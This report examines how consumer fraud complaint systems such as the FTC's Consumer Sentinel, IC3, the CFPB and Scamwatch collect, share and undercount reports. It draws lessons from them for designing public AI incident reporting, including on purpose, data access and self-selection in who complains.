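# Lessons from Consumer Fraud Complaint Systems for AI Incident Reporting

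## What are fraud complaint systems, and why compare AI incident reporting with them?

A fraud complaint system lets members of the public tell an agency or organisation about suspected fraud. It consists of a standing channel for receiving their accounts, a database that stores them, and the staff who work on them. Each account is called a report or a complaint, with no difference in meaning here. The intake is the form, website or phone line through which people submit reports. Staff or software then decide which reports to handle first and who should handle them (triage), and may pass a report to another body that has the power to act on it (referral).

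People can report fraud without proof and without having lost anything. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counted 2.6 million fraud reports for 2024 in its *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025), and only 38% of them mentioned a loss. People often report because they recognized the fraud in time and want to warn others. The FTC counts these reports without verifying them.

### The main systems

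Consumer Sentinel, which dates from 1997, is the FTC's shared database of consumer reports. Only law enforcement agencies may search it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of internet crime, groups related ones and refers them to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards complaints about financial products to the companies concerned, which reply to the customer. In 2025, 88% of the complaints it received were about credit reporting, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), so most of its caseload is not fraud in the ordinary sense. The Better Business Bureau, a private network in the United States and Canada, runs Scam Tracker, a site that publishes the reports it receives so that anyone can check a suspicious offer against them.

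Britain's national service is Report Fraud, which the City of London Police opened on 4 December 2025 to replace Action Fraud (Serious Fraud Office, *Report Fraud*, 2025). It covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland but not Scotland (The Paypers, *City of London Police launches national Report Fraud service*). Australia has Scamwatch, whose figures appear each year in the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026).

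Consumer Sentinel took in 3 million fraud reports with $15.9 billion in reported losses in 2025, the FTC told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). That was up from 2.6 million reports and $12.5 billion in 2024. Losses grew faster than reports, which the FTC attributes largely to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. The table compares these totals with those of the other services. IC3's complaint count comes from HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026), and Scam Tracker's comes from the BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026). Report Fraud is too new to have a full year of figures.

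| System | Reports in 2025 | Reported losses in 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Sentinel (fraud only) | 3 million | $15.9 billion | FTC |
| IC3 | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | HSToday; IC3 |
| CFPB (all complaints) | 6.6 million | no total | CFPB |
| BBB Scam Tracker | more than 146,000 published | no total; median $93 | BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust |
| Scamwatch | 200,675 | A$334.8 million | National Anti-Scam Centre |

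Adding up the rows would count many cases twice, because IC3 and the Better Business Bureau both contribute reports to Consumer Sentinel, and a victim may complain to several bodies. When the National Anti-Scam Centre combined Scamwatch with four other Australian sources, it subtracted 30,125 reports and A$438.1 million for duplication, leaving 481,523 reports and A$2.18 billion.

The rows also measure different things. IC3 reports higher losses than Consumer Sentinel, even though IC3 sends data to Consumer Sentinel. This is probably partly because IC3 counts crimes against businesses, including $3 billion lost to business email compromise, while the FTC's method for 2024 excluded any single reported loss of $1 million or more.

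### What an AI incident is

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or contributed to harm. Some frauds are also AI incidents. For example, a criminal might use an AI speech tool to copy a man's voice, then call his grandmother, pretend to be him, and say he has crashed a car and needs bail money within the hour, which she sends.

Fraud systems already receive reports of this sort. The FBI's annual internet crime report for 2025 was the first to give AI-related scams their own section. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) puts the totals at 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses, about 2% of the complaints IC3 received and 4% of the losses reported to it. The totals presumably leave out victims who never suspected that a voice was synthetic.

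Most kinds of AI incident do not involve a fraudster. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines AI incidents to include injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, human rights violations, and harm to property, communities or the environment caused by the development, use or malfunction of an AI system.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The grandmother has a near miss if she hangs up and calls her grandson back. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use and finds that the OECD and the European Union's AI Act count only harm that has happened, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also accepts a "near harm event". Wei and Heim, policy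 researchers at RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also include events that could have caused harm. The choice matters for a public reporting channel because fraud agencies already receive a great many reports of near misses and find them useful.

### Duties on companies and channels for the public

Some laws require companies to report AI incidents to an outside body. These duties fall on developers, which build AI systems, and sometimes on deployers, which put them to use. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require reports only for serious events, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days.

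By contrast, nobody has to use a public channel, and the person who does may be a customer, patient, job applicant or bystander with no access to the system's logs and no idea which company built it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this "citizen reporting" in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). It recommends combining it with mandatory reporting by companies and voluntary reporting under clear guidelines, since each misses things alone. Two such public channels, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, have existed for years. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), both take submissions from anyone but offer no incentive to submit, and in May 2024 they held 657 and 905 incidents respectively. Consumer Sentinel receives more fraud reports in an average six hours than the two held combined.

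Public reports can reveal AI incidents that developers cannot see. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks of general-purpose AI depend on context and may become apparent only once people are using a system. They propose a reporting system for AI modelled on those in healthcare and transport. Companies monitor their systems after release, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, may be invisible to both developer and deployer, and that detecting them then depends entirely on the people affected. For example, a landlord's screening tool could turn away a few qualified tenants in each of forty cities without any log recording an error or any single refusal looking odd.

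Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Because these were commercial services, many of those people were probably engineers and business customers. The figure is therefore evidence that automated monitors miss incidents, but it is little evidence of whether the general public would report them.

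### Why fraud is a useful comparison

Proposals for AI incident reporting usually look to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Those fields offer many lessons on investigating causes, but their reporters are often professionals, such as pilots, clinicians and security staff, who know the equipment and follow an employer's procedures. Sidhu and colleagues write that there is little work on how to support voluntary reporting by outsiders, who may have limited technical knowledge, for instance. Fraud agencies have faced that difficulty for decades, on a large enough scale for researchers to measure the results.

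People who report fraud are lay people who describe what happened to them in their own words. They may misunderstand how the fraud worked, and often cannot name the person or company responsible. People who report problems with chatbots or automated decisions are in much the same position.

Consumer fraud causes many scattered and often small harms. Online purchase scams made up 28.4% of the reports on Scam Tracker in 2025, with a median loss of $68. Police are unlikely to investigate a single $68 loss, but several hundred such reports about one website are evidence of a business worth shutting down. The pattern is visible only when someone compiles the reports. Similarly, some mistakes by AI systems look trivial in each person's case but may be serious across everyone the system has dealt with.

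Reporting is also voluntary, so an agency learns only of the cases people choose to report. People who report differ from people who do not, and the resulting distortion is called self-selection. It limits a system's coverage, meaning the share of real cases it captures and how evenly it captures them.

Responsibility for countering scams is also split among at least 13 US federal agencies, which largely work independently, according to *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026), testimony from the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Victims have to guess which agency to report to. AI incident reporting is likely to have the same problem, since a harmful system might fall under a regulator of medicines, banks, employment, privacy or product safety, depending on where it is used.

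The comparison is limited because a fraud involves an offender who means to deceive and usually a sum of money that the victim can name, while an AI incident may involve neither.

### Four jobs for one report

Fraud complaint systems show why the purpose of an AI incident reporting system should be settled first. A reporting system may exist to help the reporter, detect new problems, measure how common known problems are, or support enforcement. Agencies tend to claim several of these purposes at once. The City of London Police, for example, promises that a single form will give victims support information, build a fuller intelligence picture and speed up the law enforcement response. For AI reporting systems, Wei and Heim put the policy goal first among seven dimensions along which the systems can differ, and Sidhu and colleagues list the purpose of incident reports among the field's open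 problems.

To help the person reporting, a complaint system must act quickly and collect personal details. IC3 can alert a bank quickly enough to freeze a victim's money if the report meets certain criteria. When the CFPB forwards a complaint to a company, it nearly always does so within a day, and the company normally has 15 days to answer. Neither could help someone who withheld a name or an account number. Consumer Sentinel does not offer this kind of help because the FTC does not intervene in individual disputes.

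Detecting new problems requires a wide range of reports, and even vague ones are useful. Reports that involve no financial loss help the National Anti-Scam Centre disrupt scams before many people lose money. The free-text narrative is the most important part of a report for detection, because the form will not have a category for a new problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the same case for AI, noting that government monitoring in other fields has revealed unforeseen hazards and that some systems accept anonymous or confidential submissions to encourage people to report. An anonymous report may be enough to reveal a new failure, though the person who sent it cannot be compensated.

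Early detection helps only if it leads to a warning, and the benefit of warnings is hard to measure. The BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust estimates that Scam Tracker saved people almost $39 million in 2025. It multiplied 3,251,807 visitors by the 31.2% who came to check on a possible scam, the 41.3% of that group who said the site had helped them avoid a loss, and the median reported loss of $93. The percentages come from a survey of 2,621 visitors in a single month, and the calculation assumes that everyone who felt helped would otherwise have lost the median amount. The estimate is better evidence that people use published reports than of how much money they saved.

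Voluntary reports alone cannot measure how common a problem is, because the relation between the reported cases and all cases is unknown. The kinds of cases reported also vary greatly by channel. In Australia in 2025, only 14.1% of reports to Scamwatch involved a loss, compared with 98.4% of those that came through the banks' exchange for financial crime data. Trends in the number of reports can also be misleading. Complaints to the CFPB rose from about 352,400 in 2019 to 6,635,400 in 2025, but this does not show that financial harm grew nineteenfold. The agency itself says that credit repair firms and others misuse the complaint process.

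Raw counts of AI incidents are also ambiguous. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that a rising count may mean that AI systems have become more harmful or only that more of them are in use. Telling these apart requires an estimate of exposure, which complaints don't provide. For fraud, the usual remedy is a victimisation survey, which asks a sample of the population whether they were harmed, even if they never reported it.

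Complaint systems that support enforcement need evidence. IC3 asks complainants to keep original emails, cheques and receipts and to supply the bank accounts, addresses and phone numbers that the criminals used. Investigators need to match these details across reports, and a form that collects them properly is longer than one that only records that something odd has happened.

A single design therefore has to trade one job against another. Changing a taxonomy, the set of categories into which a system sorts reports, can keep it current as the market changes but makes comparison with earlier years harder. The FTC made such a change in 2024, when it renamed and merged some of Consumer Sentinel's categories. Access to reports also involves a trade-off. Scam Tracker can warn shoppers because its reports are public, while Consumer Sentinel restricts its records to law enforcement. The Better Business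 Bureau supplies reports to Consumer Sentinel but cannot search it because the Bureau is a private organisation.

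## How are fraud reports collected and shared?

The FTC, the CFPB and IC3 each handle the same fraud report differently. Suppose a caller claiming to be from the Social Security Administration tells a retired woman that police will arrest her unless she pays a fine. She buys $800 of gift cards at a pharmacy and reads him the numbers. An hour later she realises it was a scam and reports it to all three.

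For GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2025), auditors posed as victims, made five payments by gift card and two by wire transfer, and complained about each one to all three agencies. The seven cases show routes a report can take, but GAO warns that they cannot show how often each outcome happens.

### The FTC stores the report

On the FTC's form, the woman chooses the type of fraud from a list. She enters the amount she lost, how she paid and how the caller reached her in separate fields. Her age range is optional. The FTC then asks her to describe what happened in her own words, with any specific details she remembers. She includes the caller's threats and his excuse for wanting gift cards in this narrative.

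The FTC adds the report to Consumer Sentinel but does not try to get her money back. Its reply advises her to contact the card's issuer herself. In one of GAO's tests, the issuer froze the card and told the auditor to ask the FTC for a refund, and the FTC told the auditor to ask the issuer.

FTC staff use the reports to look for trends, warn the public and build cases. Consumer Sentinel took in more than 7,000 fraud reports a day in 2023, so any one report is unlikely to get much attention on its own.

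### The CFPB forwards it to a company

The CFPB's form is set up for complaints about legitimate companies. The woman has to choose one of 11 financial products or services (a prepaid card is probably the closest), then the issue that best describes her problem, and then the company that should respond. "Fraud or scam" is an available issue for only some products, and choosing it brings up no further questions about the type of scam. The form has no field for the amount lost, but she can explain what happened and what she would like done in open text, where she is asked to include dates and amounts.

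CFPB officials told GAO that they deliberately avoided duplicating the FTC's fraud form. When a consumer complains to the CFPB about a company, the company investigates the complaint and replies to both the CFPB and the customer. It has 15 days to give a first response and 60 to give a final one. If it misses a deadline, the CFPB's public database shows the response as late. A company that cannot act because the loss resulted from a scam may send an "administrative response" with a statement or evidence to that effect.

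Complaints about gift-card scams often never reach a company. They cannot be forwarded to the scammer, so they have to go to the card's issuer, and the CFPB can only send complaints to companies that have signed up to its portal. It forwarded one of GAO's five gift-card complaints and promised an update within 15 days, but none came. It passed the other four to Consumer Sentinel, either because the company was not in its system or because it did not handle such complaints. Even so, some warning notices beside gift-card displays in shops direct victims to the CFPB.

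The two wire-transfer complaints went further. The transfer company answered both within 15 days but refunded neither. It said it had already paid out the money in one case and had blocked the recipient in the other. The forwarding model therefore works only if the complainant names a company that takes part and can still act. Someone who doesn't know which company built an AI system would have trouble naming it.

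### IC3 refers it to investigators

IC3 asks for the woman's name and contact details. The form has separate fields for her loss, the payment method and the recipient of the money, and a narrative field for anything else. IC3 does not ask her to choose the type of crime. An earlier version of the form included that question, but people mostly chose the wrong type, which could send a complaint to the wrong investigators.

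Analysts now work out the crime type and the actual loss from the complainant's written account. A separate field for losses does not remove the need for this. FBI officials told GAO that many people may overstate a loss in the hope of faster attention, or enter the wrong figure. This is a lot of work, since IC3 received more than 2,400 complaints a day in 2023.

The analysts send complaints to FBI field offices or to other federal, state, local or foreign agencies. Each recipient decides whether to investigate. The FBI has no fixed threshold for doing so, and its field offices set their own priorities. IC3 looks mainly for crimes with large losses, many victims or a wider social impact, so an $800 gift-card loss would probably need to match other complaints before an agency investigated it.

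IC3's programme for freezing victims' money covers bank transfers within the United States that meet criteria such as a minimum amount. According to the FBI, the recovery rate is 80% for transfers that victims report within 24 hours and zero for those reported after 72 hours. The FBI says the programme froze more than $2 billion between 2018 and the end of fiscal year 2023. It would not help the woman in the example, because she paid with gift cards.

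The table sets out the differences, based on GAO's account.

| | FTC | CFPB | IC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scam | Reporter chooses from a list | "Fraud or scam" for some products, with no type | Analysts decide |
| Amount lost | Separate field | Narrative only | Separate field, which analysts check |
| Recipient of the report | Consumer Sentinel | The company named, or another agency | Field offices and other agencies |
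| Who decides whether to act | Any agency with access | The company | The agency that receives the referral |

### Who contributes to Consumer Sentinel

All three agencies put their reports into Consumer Sentinel, so a report can be available to investigators the victim has never heard of. In 2024, people sent 47% of Consumer Sentinel's fraud reports directly to the FTC, while the Better Business Bureau supplied 22% and the FBI 8%. The CFPB contributed the most complaints overall, but only 1% of the fraud reports.

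GAO reported 46 contributors in April 2025, while the FTC told Congress in March 2026 that it received reports from nearly 180 data sources. The figures differ partly because the FTC counts more kinds of bodies as sources. GAO's 46 send their own reports to the database. GAO separately mentions more than 50 other bodies that only tell people they can file a report on the FTC's website. The FTC's figure includes at least some bodies of this kind. Apple, LinkedIn and Zelle, for example, host links to the FTC's form, whereas Microsoft, MoneyGram and Western Union send reports directly.

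GAO's two groups add up to roughly 100 sources, which leaves nearly 80 unexplained. Some may be new, since FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) announced new contributors in the spring, including courts, police forces and financial institutions. It also announced that a long-standing contributor, the National Center for Disaster Fraud, had closed. Reports about one type of fraud can therefore fall because an organisation has shut down, even if the fraud itself has not declined.

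Having more sources does not necessarily add many reports. Microsoft, MoneyGram and Western Union together sent 60,000 reports in 2025, which would be only about 2% of that year's fraud reports even if all of them concerned fraud.

### Who can search it, and for how long

Law enforcement organisations must sign a confidentiality and data security agreement with the FTC before they can search Consumer Sentinel. The FTC says more than 2,000 US law enforcers have access. In *Complaints.gov* (2025), Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at both the FTC and the CFPB, reports finding 1,373 member agencies on the network's list in December 2025.

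Members use a secure website to find witnesses, compare scammers' sales pitches and see which payment methods they prefer. The software groups reports that appear to be duplicates, so investigators can tell when one person has complained to several agencies. It can also alert them when another agency has an active investigation. FBI officials consider these alerts useful but insufficient, because they reveal overlapping investigations without preventing them.

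There are good practical reasons to deny private contributors access to the fraud reports, even though the Better Business Bureau alone supplies more than a fifth of them. The reports identify people who have fallen for a scam or come close, so they would make one of the best "lead lists", which scammers use to find promising targets.

Giving companies access could also compromise investigations, because some contributors are in industries that the FTC polices. GAO describes two FTC settlements, totalling $700 million, with money transfer businesses that people had used to send money to scammers. The FTC held these businesses liable for failings that included weak anti-fraud programmes, but did not accuse them of running the scams. A company under investigation for such failings would have reason to read the complaints about itself before the FTC acted on them.

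The FTC's rule is to delete reports once they are more than five years old. It evidently does this in batches, since the 30 million reports in the database in March 2026 still included some from 2020. Deletion limits the damage if someone steals the data, but it leaves only the totals in the FTC's annual publications. Investigators therefore cannot check whether a scam that looks new resembles one from ten years ago, and nobody can re-sort old narratives under newer categories.

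### What gets lost between agencies

Some reports never reach the shared database. The FBI withholds complaints that people file on behalf of a business if the complaints name the business. Officials told GAO that many of these concern ransomware, break-ins to company databases or stolen intellectual property, and that sharing them with the FTC could damage trust in the FBI. GAO points out that this probably excludes some scam complaints too. For instance, an employee tricked into paying a false invoice would be reporting on behalf of an employer.

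The FBI also holds back complaints it has referred to a field office. This may be a more serious gap for other investigators, because the complaints IC3 chooses to refer are presumably among the most useful.

GAO identified eight federal agencies that take complaints about scams from the public, but only the FTC, the FBI and the CFPB contribute directly to Consumer Sentinel. The other five are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Homeland Security Investigations and the Secret Service. The Federal Reserve refers internet fraud to IC3 and other consumer fraud to the FTC, so some of its complaints may reach Consumer Sentinel indirectly. The Comptroller's office, which supervises national banks, cannot process a complaint from someone who is not a customer of the bank concerned, such as a victim complaining about the bank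 where the scammer keeps an account.

Even when a report reaches Consumer Sentinel, some of its contents may be hard to use. Suppose the woman in the example writes "I lost $800" on the CFPB's form. Consumer Sentinel receives her sentence as part of the narrative, and the FTC's loss total does not include the $800. This probably has little effect on the national total, because the CFPB reports so little fraud, but the same thing can happen with any contributor that does not ask about losses separately. Contributors' categories also do not always match the FTC's.

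Software can recover some of this information. A CFPB model searches complaint narratives for likely scams involving payment apps, and it found 3,210 possible cases in the complaints from 2023. The model does not cover other payment methods, so it would miss a gift-card scam, and it does not estimate losses.

GAO recommended that the agencies look for ways to collect the same basic facts, such as scam type, loss and payment method. The FBI agreed, and the FTC took no position. The FTC had told GAO that it saw no need for contributors to change their forms, because changes cost money and each agency collects data for its own purposes. CFPB officials said that even adding a question about scam type would require significant changes to their systems and tests to make sure users understood it. This is a fair objection, given what happened when IC3 asked people to choose a crime type.

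### Sharing across borders

Consumer Sentinel also includes reports from Canada's Competition Bureau, and the FTC gives some foreign law enforcement agencies access to the database. If a call centre is defrauding people in the US and Canada, investigators can find victims from both countries there. Bringing a case is much harder than finding victims, though. The FTC told Congress that collecting evidence abroad may involve hiring foreign lawyers and asking a foreign court for help, which it can refuse.

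A second arrangement deals with individual payments. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, runs a Rapid Response Program that asks foreign authorities to freeze money that victims have wired abroad. Victims cannot apply to the program directly. They have to complain to the FBI, the Secret Service, Homeland Security Investigations or the Postal Inspection Service, and that agency may then refer the case. Reporting only to the FTC does not start this process, and victims need to know that while there is still money to freeze.

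### The CFPB's public database

The CFPB has published complaints since 2012. Anyone can search its database by company, issue and outcome. Meyer counted at least 176 federal and state agencies that take consumer complaints in the United States, and found that the CFPB was the only one with a public database of individual complaints.

For more than ten years the database also included narratives. Under the policy in CFPB's *Disclosure of Consumer Complaint Narrative Data* (2015), the agency could publish a narrative only if the consumer had opted in and the agency had removed personal information. According to Pluta's *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database* (2026), the CFPB also waited for the company to confirm that the person was a real customer. The company could then publish a response next to the narrative.

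On 14 August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing complaint narratives and charts showing patterns in the complaints. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026) explains that the database remains because the Dodd-Frank Act requires it. The CFPB moved the old narratives to an online reading room for records released under the Freedom of Information Act. It said it would keep handling complaints and sharing them securely with the FTC and other agencies.

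The CFPB's complaint service is still running in late 2026, though under strain. Complaints more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. In June 2026 the CFPB overhauled the portal, blaming abuse by social media influencers and credit repair firms (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). The agency's future has also been in doubt. Its acting director, Russell Vought, said in October 2025 that he wanted to close it within months.

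### Should the public be able to read complaints?

Financial companies had objected to the narratives for years. NAFCU's *CFPB to continue publishing consumer complaints* describes an earlier round of the dispute, in which credit unions warned that inaccurate narratives could damage their reputations. The CFPB asked for comments in 2018 and received nearly 26,000. Its then director, Kathy Kraninger, decided to keep publishing the complaints and added disclaimers.

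In 2026 the CFPB accepted the companies' case and now says that complaint narratives are one-sided, unverified and unrepresentative, that they do not always describe illegal conduct, and that publishing them harms companies needlessly. AFSA, a lenders' trade association, similarly writes in *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026) that "a complaint is a claim, not a finding."

Scott Pluta, who ran the CFPB's complaint office, disputes each of these reasons. He argues that the narratives were not one-sided, since companies could reply, and that they were better verified than Amazon or Google reviews, since companies had confirmed that each complainant was a customer. He adds that shoppers can learn from a bad experience even if it broke no law. He also objects that the CFPB dropped the narratives without a public consultation, although it had held a 60-day one, which drew about 30,000 letters,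 before introducing them.

Pluta's answer on verification is only partly convincing. Confirming that someone is a customer does not show that her account is true. It also does little to prevent the abuse the CFPB complains about, because a credit repair firm can file a dubious complaint for a person who has a credit file. Pluta himself asks why more companies did not use the space to reply, which suggests that many narratives appeared without the company's side.

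Complaints are unrepresentative, but that is a poor reason to remove narratives in particular. The problem is worst for counts, since a large bank may attract more complaints simply by having more customers. Yet anyone can still use the remaining database to count complaints by company. A narrative can be useful without being typical, provided readers treat it as a lead rather than a statistic.

Consumer groups say that publicity makes companies behave better. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, Mike Litt of the campaign group PIRG says that nearly six million people have obtained some kind of relief through the CFPB, and that companies fix problems because complaints are public. The figure does not establish that publicity led to the relief, because companies were also responding to a regulator that tracked their deadlines,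 and the two pressures are difficult to separate. If companies become less helpful now that complaint narratives are private, that would be some evidence for Litt's view.

There is better evidence that outsiders used the narratives to find problems. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, describes repeatedly relying on the narratives as a data reporter at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom. Some people in the financial industry wanted them too. Tal (2026), in *CFPB's removal of customer complaint data is a major mistake*, argues that companies have lost a valuable source of business intelligence.

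By 2023 the ten largest US banks were using chatbots for customer service, but according to Meyer no complaint form in the country asked specifically about AI. However, anyone could search the CFPB's complaint narratives for "human" and find customers who had tried to reach a person. In a 2025 complaint, a customer described 19 failed attempts over two days to get past an automated system. CFPB staff can still run such a search on new complaints, but journalists, researchers and rival companies now depend on what the agency releases.

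### Proposals for a single federal system

The large number of places to complain has led to calls for a single one. In July 2026, Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) recommended integrating more than a dozen federal complaint centres for fraud and scams. They also called for consistent terminology and a single task force to lead the government's work. The recommendations do not oblige any agency to change its form or give up its database.

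Meyer proposes a national site called Complaints.gov that would leave existing agencies in place. At first it would only direct people to the right agency, so someone in Alabama with a complaint about an insurer would be sent to the state's insurance commissioner. Later, agencies could connect their own forms to a shared system. A state attorney general's office would keep its own website and reply in its own name, while the data passed through Complaints.gov. Eventually people could file and track complaints on the site itself. The public could read redacted complaints, including the narratives of people who agreed to publish them.

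The first stage looks fairly easy and would help people who do not know where to go, but it would not make the reports more consistent. The later stages would face the obstacles GAO found when it asked agencies to align their forms, including the cost of changing old systems and the difficulty of writing questions that the public answers correctly. Meyer, who helped build the CFPB's system, is confident that it could be scaled up. But that system works by forwarding complaints to companies, and GAO's gift-card tests suggest that it would need a different route for scams.

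A single system would also need rules about who can read which reports. The FBI withholds business victims' complaints even from the FTC, while Meyer wants the public to be able to read consumers' stories. One repository could have separate access rules for each kind of report, but this would preserve some of the present divisions even if everyone used the same form.

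## How much fraud goes unreported, and by whom?

Most fraud victims never tell a public authority. The evidence comes from victimisation surveys and from lawsuits in which investigators could compare complaints with the company's own customer records.

### What surveys find

For the FTC's most recent fraud survey, in 2017, Gallup interviewed 3,717 adults by phone. *Mass-Market Consumer Fraud in the United States* (Anderson, 2019) reports that 15.9% of them had been victims of fraud in the previous year. Scaled up to the whole population, the results imply 40.0 million adult victims and 61.8 million incidents.

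Interviewers asked people about particular purchases and payments, and the FTC decided from the answers which ones counted as fraud. For example, it counted people as victims of weight-loss fraud if they had used a product advertised as making it easy to lose a lot of weight and had lost less than half the weight they expected. This method counts people who do not think of themselves as victims, but presumably also some who were only disappointed.

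*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) combines the 2017 survey with those from 2005 and 2011. About 45% of victims had complained to someone other than family and friends, usually a business involved in the sale. Thirty percent had complained to the seller or manufacturer, and about 12% to a bank, card company or other payment service. Less than 3% had complained to any government body, about half of them to the local police or a local consumer office. Just over 2% had complained to a Better Business Bureau. In total, 4.8% had complained to a government body or a Bureau.

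Complaint rates barely changed between 2005 and 2017, although complaining online presumably became much easier over those years.

Complaint rates varied greatly by type of fraud. Of the people who were charged for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to somebody, but fewer than 20% of those who paid for a fraudulent computer repair did. About 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to the government or a Better Business Bureau, compared with less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product.

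*Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) describes the steps that lead to a complaint, which help to explain these differences. Victims first have to realise that someone has defrauded them. An unexpected charge appears on a bank statement, but a person who takes a useless supplement may credit it with an improvement that would have happened anyway, and a person who loses money in a pyramid scheme may blame their own lack of talent for selling. Victims who realise may complain to the company, and they usually stop there if it refunds them. The rest have to know which agency to contact and decide that a complaint is worth their time, even though it may mostly benefit other people.

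The US Justice Department has estimated that about 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement, at least five times the rate Anderson found for reports to all government bodies. The two figures probably differ mainly because they are based on different definitions of a victim. If a seller defrauds 100 people and three of them report it, the reporting rate is 3%. But if only 20 of the 100 would call themselves fraud victims, a survey that relied on their own judgement would find three reports among 20 victims, a rate of 15%.

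Weight-loss products alone cannot account for the gap. They made up 10.0 million of the 61.8 million incidents in 2017, and leaving them all out would raise Anderson's figure from 4.8% to less than 6%. The FTC's survey excludes investment fraud, where losses are often large and victims have more reason to go to the police.

Anderson's figures describe only the United States, and the newest data behind them are nine years old. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) still relies on them.

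### Telling harm apart from willingness to complain

An area may produce few complaints because its residents suffered little fraud or because they suffered a lot and didn't report it. Complaints alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

Evidence about older people shows how easily a lower rate of victimization can be mistaken for reluctance to report. GAO writes that older adults are less likely to report scams, and cites FTC data in which they report losing money less often than younger adults. But the FTC's survey found that people aged 65 and over were generally victims less often, so fewer loss reports need not mean more reluctance. Older adults send the FTC more fraud reports per head than younger adults do, though about 74% of their reports in 2024 mentioned no loss. Anderson found no statistically significant link between a victim's age and the likelihood of complaining.

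Devesh Raval, an economist at the FTC, found a way to separate harm from willingness to complain. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018), he used nine completed law enforcement cases for which the FTC had both a customer database and a list of complaints about the company. He treated everyone in the customer database as a victim and divided the number of complaints in each case by the number of victims to get a complaint-to-victim ratio.

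| Case | Type of business or fraud | Victims | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | Undisclosed | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 0.35 | $40–$90 |
| Ideal | Payday loan applications | 2,010,169 | 1,403 | 0.70 | $30–$40 |
| SimplePure | Dietary supplements | 681,124 | 650 | 0.95 | $90 |
| WinFixer | Computer security | 304,493 | 1,062 | 3.5 | $60 |
| Platinum | Payday loan applications | 69,576 | 510 | 7.3 | $110 |
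| AdvStrategy | Business opportunity | 11,361 | 322 | 28.3 | $2,200 |
| Guidance | Business coaching | 6,696 | 193 | 28.8 | $1,600–$8,000 |
| PHLG | Money transfers for impostor scams | 2,641 | 289 | 109.4 | $500 |
| MoneyNow | Business opportunity | 1,801 | 259 | 143.8 | $2,800 |

People were much more likely to complain when they had lost more. But even in MoneyNow, where the average victim lost about $2,800, there was only one complaint for every seven victims. Complaint rates for fraud in general may be lower still, because Raval could only study companies that the FTC had pursued and that had drawn at least 150 complaints, the minimum his statistics required.

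Raval then compared areas, using victims' and complainants' zip codes and census data. In the Ideal case, the company bought the details of people applying for payday loans and charged them without providing any service. Residents of majority-Black zip codes were victimised at a rate 162% above the national average but complained at a rate only 82% above it, so they sent about 30% fewer complaints per victim than the country as a whole. Without the customer lists, their high complaint rate might have suggested that they were unusually willing to come forward.

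Raval fitted a statistical model to all nine cases and 28,604 zip codes to estimate how each characteristic of an area, such as income, education or age, affected its complaint rate and its victim rate. The difference between the two effects shows how that characteristic changes the complaint-to-victim ratio when the others stay the same.

The number of complaints per victim fell by 61% as the Black share of an area's population rose from 0 to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the Hispanic share. If victims in an area with no Black residents sent 100 complaints, the same number of victims in an otherwise similar, entirely Black area would send 39.

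The result does not depend on one unusual company. The estimated ratio fell as the Black share rose in all nine cases, significantly in six. It fell as the Hispanic share rose in seven cases, significantly in five. These figures come from the working paper. The published version, *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval 2020, *Marketing Science*), reaches the same conclusions.

Other characteristics mattered less. Doubling an area's median income raised the ratio by 31%, while going from an entirely rural area to an entirely urban one lowered it by 31%. Raval found no clear effect of age or college education, but in Anderson's surveys, better-educated victims complained more.

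Anderson also found Latinos less likely to complain than other groups, but the differences between racial and ethnic groups as a whole were not statistically significant. This does not contradict Raval, because the 2017 survey included too few complainants to compare groups reliably. Roughly 590 respondents were victims, and at a rate of 4.8%, fewer than 30 of them would have complained to a public body or a Better Business Bureau.

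Unlike survey data, Raval's figures describe areas rather than individuals, so they cannot prove that a Black victim is less likely to complain than a white neighbour.

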